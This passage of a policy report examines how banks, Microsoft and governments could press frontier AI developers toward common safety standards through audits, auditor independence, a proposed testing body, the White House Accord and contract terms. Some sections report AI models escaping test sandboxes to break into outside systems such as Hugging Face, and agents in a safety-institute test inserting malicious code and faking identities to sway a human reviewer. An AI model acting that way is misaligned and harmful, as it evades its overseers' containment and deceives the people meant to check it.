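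Developers' frontier safety frameworks directly address developer-level safeguards, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection of model weights. A bank that writes a framework into a contract should name the version in force at signing, because the developer can later rewrite it. Developers mostly check their own compliance, although some also invite outside testers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a common standard for developers. Developers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess severe risks, protect model weights, report serious incidents and write a safety report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already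 shown to be safe or they have tried and failed to find qualified evaluators.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Office supervises the developers and receives their full reports, which customers don't get. The bank could require a developer to remain a signatory and to share its safety reports with sensitive parts removed. But signing is only a promise to follow the code, and no auditor issues a certificate that the bank could use to check whether the developer has kept it.

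| Standard | What it examines | Who checks | Does it reach developer-level safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification firm | Partly: it covers procedures, within a scope that the developer chooses |
| SOC 2 | Controls over data and computer systems | An accounting firm | Partly: it can cover weight security, but not dangerous capabilities |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An outside auditor and technical testers | Very little |
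| Frontier safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities, weight security and the developer's planned responses | Mostly the developer | Yes, but each developer writes its own rules |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Severe risks, weight security and incidents | The developer, outside evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office | Yes, with the same commitments for every signatory |

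The certificates that a bank can get most easily therefore provide the least information about developer-level safeguards. Of these documents, the EU code would be the best basis for a common standard today, but the bank would need to add its own requirement for an auditor's report.

### How closely an auditor can look

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by outsiders with secure access to information that the developer doesn't publish. They propose that auditors check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety.

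Because audits vary so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. They recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more access to private information, relies less on the company's word and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
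- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Naming one of these levels would make the bank's clause much stronger. A developer required to provide "an independent audit" will probably choose the shallowest one available, which might examine only a single product. If the clause requires AAL-2, the auditor must also examine the company.

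Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-4 audit, so auditing is still far from solving the problem in Plambeck and Taylor's model, where suppliers hide violations from auditors. Better access might help in the meantime. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised to accept would have permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Someone who works inside the company every day is more likely to notice an untested model than someone who visits once a year, though even employees don't see everything.

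Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers require frontier AI audits when governments buy AI, with stronger requirements for uses such as health and defence. Their advice is addressed to governments, but a bank could use the same levels in its own contracts. They also recommend a system for accrediting auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, like the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

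Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company. They may well be right that more auditing is needed, but they or their employers could also gain from it. The co-authors expect boards and executives, and sometimes regulators, to see the full audit report, while outsiders such as a bank may get a summary with sensitive details removed. A bank that wants more has to require it in the contract.

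### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor can inspect a company closely and still write a false report, especially if the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India.

The state required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed several things:

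1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technical staff to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

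A buyer may have learned almost nothing from a certificate under the old system. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed for particles but only 41 complied with the limit. If the auditors never failed a compliant plant, all 41 were among the 93, so a plant that passed had a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random. If the false passes then fell by 80%, from 52 to about 10, a plant that passed would have roughly an 80% chance of complying.

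This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because they were introduced together. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate, whereas a bank would have to impose penalties itself.

AI safety is also much harder to measure than smoke. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and show that the first was wrong, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Very few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment would mean choosing among a handful.

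The twenty banks could still copy the main idea by each paying into a fund, having someone outside the AI industry choose the auditor, and paying a second team to repeat part of the work. If the audit costs $10 million and the second team costs $2 million, each bank would pay $600,000 a year. The banks would have much better reason to believe the result than if the developer had hired the auditor. Brundage and colleagues likewise call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

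### The proposed testing body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another way to pay for testing. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms under government oversight. According to the technology news site TechCentral, developers would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. It would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deceptive behaviour. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, passing them could later become compulsory for selling a frontier model in the United States.

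The tests would apply to models, but Hassabis also wants the body to encourage some practices for developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* lists publishing technical details, keeping internal security up to standard, vetting key staff and putting enough resources into safety research. A developer's own staff could use a dangerous model for months before a pre-release test took place.

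OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a body of this kind with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. None of the three is known to have announced a launch, so the bank can't yet name the body's standard in a contract.

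The companies first wanted federal oversight, but they now intend to go ahead without it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The proposed authority would write rules for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are still unsettled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that it would also set out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should test models itself.

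FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. Without comparable power, the new authority could easily become a discussion group that developers could ignore. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in TechCentral's article that voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He says similar international bodies succeeded because breaking their rules had real consequences.

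Purchase conditions could serve as a penalty if the authority has none of its own. The authority could write the test and certify the auditors, and the banks could buy only from developers that pass. Food retailers do roughly the same when they use certification programmes that they don't run.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objects to leading American developers writing the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they would protect. His worry is reasonable, since a developer with a huge safety department might prefer tests that cost $100 million because a smaller rival couldn't afford them. Separately, competition law may not allow the developers to cooperate in this way.

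Hassabis's design offers a partial reply, since it would exempt start-ups and academic projects that don't make frontier models and wouldn't give developers a majority on the board. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that the exemption avoids the charge that established companies want to hold back smaller ones. The developers' later plan also has a gap in coverage, because its first round of evaluations isn't expected to include Meta or many makers of open models.

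This reply is much weaker once buyers use the test in their contracts. Suppose the authority exempts Cohere from the test because its models aren't powerful enough, and twenty banks then require every supplier to have passed. Cohere would lose their business because it lacked a certificate that the authority didn't require and that it perhaps couldn't get. The banks could avoid this by accepting proof of exemption as well as a pass, and by refusing to use the standard unless smaller developers have a say in writing it.

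Cohere's conduct suggests that it would accept common rules from a broader group. In November 2026 it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing and common technical standards. Google and Meta didn't sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

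### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page accord is not legally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as four layers of controls and audits. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process.

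These commitments reach developer-level safeguards, since they cover models in training as well as products on sale. But according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, they set no common auditor or single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which has the auditor assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A developer with weak controls could therefore pass, as could one with strict controls. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but the Accord isn't a common standard until they have developed them.

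Officials and the companies met again on 3 December. According to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The reported agreement includes no date for finishing an audit and no promise to show one to customers.

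Each company also appears free to choose its own auditor and pay it directly, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. AI companies may behave better than the Indian factories did, since a false report could badly damage a famous company. But a bank shouldn't rely on that if it can pay for a second opinion.

Even so, the Accord makes the bank's request much cheaper for a developer to meet. By the earlier figures, refusing the twenty banks might cost Anthropic only $15 million, while the audit and the changes it requires would cost $200 million. But if Anthropic is already paying for an auditor, sharing the report with those banks might cost well under $15 million. The main drawback might be embarrassment if the report were bad, but a developer that refused to share it would make its customers wonder why.

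The government's tests would be harder for a bank to use. The administration finalised plans in August for voluntary cybersecurity assessments of advanced models, and PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks might treat them as a seal of inspection. But the programme follows an order for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and a high score could mean that a model is more dangerous. The government also hadn't released its metrics or announced what results it would disclose, so a bank couldn't sensibly require a pass because it wouldn't know what a pass meant.

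The bank shouldn't make signing the Accord a condition either. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A bank that bought only from signatories would rule out models from Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral without knowing whether they were any less safe. It would do better to specify what an auditor must examine, the assurance level required and who may choose the auditor, and then accept any developer that passes the audit.

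## What have companies that buy AI asked for so far, and what does it leave out?

Large companies talked a great deal about AI risk in 2025 and 2026, but no group of them has announced that it will buy only from frontier developers that meet a common safety standard. Some may have stricter terms in private, since companies rarely publish their contracts. Their public actions are of four kinds:

- They share information about risks and attacks.
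- They tighten their own controls on how their staff and software use AI.
- They lobby governments.
- They set purchase conditions.

A developer can lose a contract by ignoring a purchase condition, while it can usually ignore a discussion group at no cost.

| Date | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | JPMorgan Chase writes an open letter to its suppliers | A public request, which binds nobody |
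| June 2025 | Eight software firms launch the AI Integrators Council | Lobbying |
| December 2025 | JPMorgan updates its security rules for suppliers | Purchase condition, on ordinary security |
| March 2026 | Microsoft updates its rules for suppliers, including suppliers of AI | Purchase condition, on AI |
| July and August 2026 | Jamie Dimon recruits companies to an alliance on AI risk | Sharing information, with some lobbying |
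| After July 2026 | Several US banks restrict their own AI agents | Own controls |
| October 2026 | Three US financial firms block their customers' AI agents | Own controls |
| November 2026 | Seven companies launch America's AI Deployer Council | Lobbying |

### JPMorgan's letter and its supplier rules

Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, addressed his letter to the bank's outside suppliers. Alger (2025), in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*, quotes his warning that software as a service, which runs on the supplier's computers and is used over the internet, is "quietly enabling cyber attackers". Opet also wrote that JPMorgan's suppliers had suffered a number of incidents since 2022, according to CPOstrategy's *JP Morgan open letter highlights security vulnerabilities of AI procurement* (2025). According to CeFPro Connect's summary,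 he wanted software that is "secure and resilient by design".

Accounts differ on whether the letter demanded anything about AI. *Infrastructure for Trust* (Buckley, 2025), a post for the British trade association techUK, says that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data, model development, fairness assessments and monitoring. This would be an unusually early AI purchase condition from a very large buyer. But Alger and CeFPro Connect describe the letter as a warning about software security, so Buckley probably overstates its demands. In any case, the letter's requests would bind a supplier only if they were in its contract.

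JPMorganChase also has binding rules for suppliers, set out in its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025). Under changes made that December, suppliers must separate their networks according to risk, run a formal programme of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and feed their security logs into a central monitoring system. These rules mostly protect the bank's data and services while they are in a supplier's hands.

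One rule requires suppliers to tell JPMorgan before they make changes that materially affect its services. This could be useful for AI, because the bank could argue that a software firm must warn it before replacing one developer's model with another's. However, the update also removed an explicit duty to notify JPMorgan about fraud and threats. Suppliers must still promptly report any loss or misuse of personal information, and other parts of their contracts may cover the rest.

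### Microsoft's condition for AI suppliers

Microsoft has gone further. In 2024 it circulated a draft of new supplier requirements that dealt with AI, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements* (2024). By March 2026, the rules in Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) worked as follows:

1. A supplier states whether it provides AI systems that it develops or controls, or sets up and runs AI systems for Microsoft. The guide's examples of AI systems include large language models and general-purpose models.
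2. The supplier declares each year that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, which include a section on AI.
3. An independent assessor checks the supplier against the AI section, or the supplier submits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead.
4. Microsoft marks the supplier green or red, and its purchasing software stops new work with a supplier marked red.

New suppliers can't start work until they complete the process, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. A supplier that changes its profile and takes more than 90 days to complete the resulting tasks could be removed from Microsoft's payment system.

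Microsoft's programme is the clearest public example of a purchase condition on AI. It applies the same written rules to many suppliers, requires outside evidence that they comply, and excludes those that don't. Microsoft didn't need to form a coalition, so it avoided the free-rider problem.

As written, the rule would cover a frontier developer that supplies Microsoft with a model, although Microsoft may have negotiated different terms with suppliers as important as OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if the rule applies to them in full, it may change little. Anthropic already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and because a developer chooses what its certificate covers, a developer could satisfy Microsoft without letting anyone examine how it tests unreleased models.

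Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports that the 2026 update cut the number of requirements from 67 to 63, mostly by combining or refining the rules on AI. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has an interest in suppliers taking the rules seriously. The shorter list may be no weaker, especially if the old one required the same evidence twice.

Microsoft could add a stronger standard to the programme with little extra work if, for example, the developers' proposed testing body published one. The programme already requires suppliers that handle Microsoft customers' payment data to hold a certificate under the card networks' security standard, which Microsoft didn't write.

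### Lobbying and information sharing before the summer of 2026

Other companies focused on the federal government. The AI Integrators Council, whose members include Salesforce, Atlassian, Box and Docusign, wants lawmakers to understand how these companies build AI into the software they sell, Axios (2025) reports. The council also wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, according to ExecutiveBiz. These companies have an interest in who is responsible when a developer's model fails inside their product.

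Just Security reports that the Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, joined Google and OpenAI in supporting federal rules that would override conflicting state laws on AI. A single set of rules would save companies a lot of work, but it could also remove safety duties that states had imposed on developers, depending on what the federal rules required.

JPMorgan, Mastercard and the software company Intuit joined a committee at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. The group's *Enterprise AI* says the committee will identify good practices for organisations that use AI. JPMorgan also worked with the group on a forum about AI governance before the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026. Companies can learn what to ask a supplier at such meetings, but the meetings don't oblige suppliers to answer.

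### Dimon's coalition

In July 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began calling other chief executives about AI risk. He wanted them to join an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had founded with Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the outreach covered more than 40 companies (published by CNA as *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*). These included banks, energy and water companies, telecoms firms, airlines and railways.

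It isn't clear how many of these companies joined. Almazora (2026) writes in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* that the effort had already "drawn" more than 40 companies, but relies on Reuters, whose sources described companies that Dimon and the alliance were contacting. The alliance hadn't disclosed any results.

According to Reuters' sources, the members would work out how they use AI, what risks it poses and what safeguards they need, then take these questions to the Trump administration. They would also warn each other about problems as they arose. One source said the alliance aimed to have the new arrangement fully working by the end of 2026. None of the reported plans involves refusing to buy from a developer.

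Information sharing could still improve safety. The US government's Gold Eagle initiative, also launched in July, brings developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies together to share software vulnerabilities that advanced models find. A water company, for example, could then fix a flaw before an attacker uses it. This can work without any change to the developer's own practices, which makes cooperation easier but limits what it can achieve.

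### Banks restrict AI agents

Banks changed their behaviour most in response to an incident at companies that sell or support AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some experimental models. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI confirmed the breach on 21 July, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*.

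Hindustan Times, citing banking and industry sources, reports that several large and mid-sized US banks responded by examining their own agents. These incidents had not harmed any bank, but some banks set up teams to find out how the models had escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

The new restrictions resemble the rules for a junior employee. An agent gets its own identity, can reach only the systems it needs, and can't alter the records of what it has done. Banks also limit how long it can work and how much it can do. Some are studying how to detect an agent that is using a human employee's password, and reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent. Since a disconnected agent leaves work undone, they are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

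These measures make sense, and a bank can introduce them without a developer's permission. They protect the bank and its customers from the bank's own agents. But they wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it were running at OpenAI.

One source told Hindustan Times that the breach had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. This might punish developers for poor testing even though no bank set a condition, but if banks slow their purchases from every developer, careful developers lose sales along with careless ones. Developers would have a better reason to improve their testing if banks moved their spending to whichever developer had the best controls.

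### Outside agents

Banks also acted against agents that their customers use. National Law Review (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup and the brokerage firm Charles Schwab took steps in October to stop outside agents from logging in with customers' passwords or transferring customers' money. Wells Fargo still allows such agents, but its new terms make customers responsible for everything the agents do. JPMorgan added a similar rule to its customer agreement, which takes effect in January 2027.

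Security is a good reason for these blocks, because an agent with a customer's password can do anything the customer can, and the bank can't tell the two apart. But the banks also have a commercial motive, since the blocks may protect them from competition. A household with $10,000 in a current account earns $10 a year at 0.1% interest, but would earn $330 at 3.3%. An agent could move the money to a higher-paying account automatically, and by one estimate this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

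The banks control something the agents need, much as card networks control access to card payments, but they don't buy the agents they exclude. Amazon, Delta and Yelp have also shut out some agents. Meta, whose Muse assistant prompted much of the concern, says it is developing a protocol to tell companies when an agent is acting for a customer. Meta may have planned this anyway, but a shopping or banking assistant is worth much less if large companies refuse to deal with it. So companies may get some product changes from developers more easily by controlling access to their own services than by threatening to cancel a contract.

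### Supervisors' questions become suppliers' questions

Banks also ask about AI because government supervisors question them about it. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have asked banks about the limits on their AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and how to shut the agents down. They also ask whether banks use Chinese AI. The European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine backup systems that can run independently of their main computers.

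A bank often can't answer these questions without help from its suppliers:

- A US supervisor asks whether the bank can track and audit an agent's decisions. The bank needs to know what records the software firm keeps and whether it can have a copy.
- A euro-zone supervisor asks the bank to map the outside AI providers it depends on. The bank has to ask the software firm whose model is inside the loan assistant, and whose model will be there next month.
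- The supervisor also asks whether the bank can switch a system off and restart it in a controlled way. The bank then needs to know how much warning it will get before a developer withdraws a model, and what will happen to unfinished work.

If supervisors ask many banks the same question, the banks will put similar questions to many suppliers. Each bank has to satisfy its own supervisor, so none can gain by leaving the work to competitors. This solves part of the free-rider problem without a coalition. A supplier may eventually prefer to publish a single audited answer for all the banks.

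But supervisors had only begun this process by October. Khaleej Times' sources say that US regulators were still gathering information and weren't yet telling banks what to do, and that British authorities would rather work with the industry than add requirements. The questions they describe also concern risks to banks. A supervisor could ask how a bank's AI developer isolates dangerous models during testing, but none of the reported questions covers this.

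### The AI Deployer Council

America's AI Deployer Council launched on 19 November 2026. Its members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they set out a policy agenda and complain that corporate America has "so far been left out of the conversation", Mills reports. The group also hopes to convince a sceptical public of AI's benefits.

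The Council's adviser, John Bailey, complains that developers don't have to tell their customers about incidents, and official plans seem to support his point. In October, President Trump's AI task force agreed to develop ways for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards), according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House account doesn't mention warning customers.

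A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model needs to know if the model has a serious flaw. The Council's members don't have to wait for a law to get this information. JPMorgan already makes suppliers report some data losses, and it could ask developers to report safety incidents in the same way. Lobbying is a sensible next step if developers have already refused such requests, but if the members haven't asked, they still have a fairly cheap option to try, since reporting an incident costs a developer much less than an outside audit.

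A notice clause would help only the companies that had it. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists in 34 countries called in October for a body that would record significant safety incidents and make them public. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed their open letter. A public register would give the Council's members most of the information they want, and it would also inform people who have never bought a model. It might have to delay some details until developers had fixed the flaws, so large customers could still want a private warning.

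### Harm outside the contract

A buyer has good reason to want a reliable model, prompt warning of faults and a service that stays available. The Hugging Face breach shows how much harm can fall outside those interests. OpenAI was testing experimental models, which it said had fewer safeguards than its public products. A bank could have inspected the model it was paying for, found no problem, and learned nothing about the test.

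Suppose careless testing exposes organisations around the world to $100 million of expected damage a year, and better isolation would prevent all of it for $40 million. The developer should pay for the isolation. But if twenty banks each expect to suffer $500,000 of the damage, isolation would save them $10 million between them. They would have no financial reason to pay $40 million for it, even if they cooperated perfectly.

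Most of the requests so far would have done little to prevent such a breach:

| Request or action | Who mainly benefits | Would it have made the breach less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents to customers | Customers | No, because notice comes afterwards |
| Warning before a developer withdraws a model | Customers | No |
| Limits on a bank's own agents | The bank and its customers | No |
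| Microsoft's assessment of AI suppliers | Microsoft and users of its products | Only if it covered the developer's testing |
| A containment standard for developers | Customers and outsiders | Probably, if developers followed it |

The scientists' letter directly proposes industry-wide containment standards, under which developers would at first keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks and under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering mistakes, not an existential risk from AI. He may be right about the cause, but a containment standard is also a reasonable way to prevent engineering mistakes.

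The problem doesn't seem to be confined to OpenAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after the breach and found three cases out of 141,006 in which a model had reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000, so a developer that tests on this scale should expect a few failures.

Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in a controlled test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to influence a human reviewer. The institute switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so the results don't measure how a bank's agent would behave. Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors* quotes the institute's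 conclusion that harm can come from agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting", as well as from people who misuse public models.

### When a developer switches off a model

Buyers' interests can conflict directly with the public's over shutdowns. Mills reports that Bailey is worried about a "kill switch". This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because an airline or a bank could harm many people if its systems failed without warning.

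A US government order on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave companies a small example of the problem. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), existing Fable sessions ended in errors, and software that called the model stopped getting answers. New sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic advised firms that had built on Fable to switch models.

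The danger that prompted the order was disputed. Stan (2026) reports in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic called the action a disproportionate response to a contested jailbreak. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal. Few companies could have built critical systems on Fable in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would probably do much more damage.

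An invented example shows when a delay would be justified. Suppose that switching off a model immediately costs its customers $30 million, while giving them thirty days to move costs them $5 million. The delay saves customers $25 million. If the model does $2 million of harm to outsiders each day, the delay adds $60 million of harm, so the developer should switch it off immediately. If the model does $500,000 of harm a day, the delay adds only $15 million and is justified. The delay is worth it as long as the harm stays below about $830,000 a day.

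Customers who count only their own losses would ask for the delay in both cases. The developer might agree too readily, because it would keep earning money from the model. Someone who represents outsiders needs a say in the decision, especially when nobody can measure the daily harm reliably.

Backup plans reduce this conflict. If preparation cuts customers' costs from an immediate shutdown from $30 million to $8 million, a thirty-day delay saves them only $3 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if the model does less than $100,000 of harm a day. The backup processes that banks are testing for their own agents could therefore help outsiders, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous model sooner when its customers can cope without it. A developer could offer customers a tested fallback model in return for the right to switch off an unsafe one immediately.

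TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* links the testing body that Hassabis proposed in July to the industry's wish to avoid another chaotic withdrawal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among the first to endorse the proposal. Testing a model before release could spare customers and outsiders a sudden shutdown, although it can't catch every fault.

### Buyers as potential victims

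Large buyers also have a reason to care about models they don't use. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, Khaleej Times reports. A developer's weak safeguards may therefore harm a bank that isn't its customer. Dimon made a similar point in July when he compared giving people access to Mythos with handing out ballistic missiles.

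This gives buyers a much larger stake in the developer's safety. In the earlier example, twenty banks expected to bear $10 million of the $100 million in damage from careless testing. Suppose instead that forty large companies, including power and water suppliers, each expect to bear $1.5 million. Together they would save $60 million a year if the developer isolated its models, more than the $40 million cost. They would then have a financial reason to demand the safeguard, which would also benefit everyone else.

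But the companies might find it cheaper to defend themselves. If each of the forty could prevent its own damage by spending $500,000 on security, together they would spend only $20 million. The other $40 million of damage would still fall on outsiders such as hospitals and small firms. The total cost to society would be $60 million, compared with $40 million for fixing the problem at the developer. The banks' response to the Hugging Face breach looks more like this outcome, since they strengthened their own systems and aren't reported to have demanded changes to OpenAI's testing.

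A bank can defend itself by keeping clean copies of its data, but it can't protect the power grid or its customers' confidence in other banks. The International Monetary Fund warned in October that a major attack on one critical service or financial institution could undermine confidence more widely. The more damage spreads like this, the stronger the case for large companies to insist on safeguards from AI developers.

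Even then, these buyers have a financial interest in preventing only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Shareholders in a company worth $50 billion can lose at most about $50 billion on their shares, whether the total damage is $100 billion or $10 trillion. Its managers may care about the rest as citizens, but the company has no financial reason to pay more to prevent it. Buyers who are also potential victims are therefore more likely to demand protection against ordinary cyberattacks than against the rare disasters that frontier safety standards are partly meant to prevent.

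## What does government purchasing show about the power of a dominant buyer?

The twenty banks need one another because none of them spends enough alone. If any single buyer can make rival developers meet the same safety standard, it is probably a government, which can make a demand without recruiting other buyers. A government also has a duty to protect people who never buy an AI model.

### What a government can do that a company can't

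CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* that the US government often requires companies to comply with its policies to win contracts. Because so many large companies sell to the government, its cybersecurity framework has become a "de facto standard" worldwide.

The US government is not yet a dominant buyer of frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Based on the figures given earlier, Anthropic's five largest customers spend an average of nearly thirty times as much.

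The US government's legal powers matter more than its spending when it sets terms for suppliers. One White House purchasing rule can bind dozens of agencies, while a rule at JPMorgan binds only JPMorgan and its suppliers. A company that drops a supplier withdraws only its own money, but some laws also let the government stop its contractors from using that supplier's products in government work.

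### The Pentagon's demand

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding that they should.

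In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Like the bank's audit, the order set one requirement for every supplier, but the Pentagon wanted developers to impose fewer restrictions, whereas the bank wants them to accept more safeguards.

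Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to direct weapons without human control, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's position also had some merit. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic wanted the military to call it in real time to request an exception. Commanders could hardly rely on this arrangement during a battle. However, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its contract restrictions or see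 how the Pentagon used Claude.

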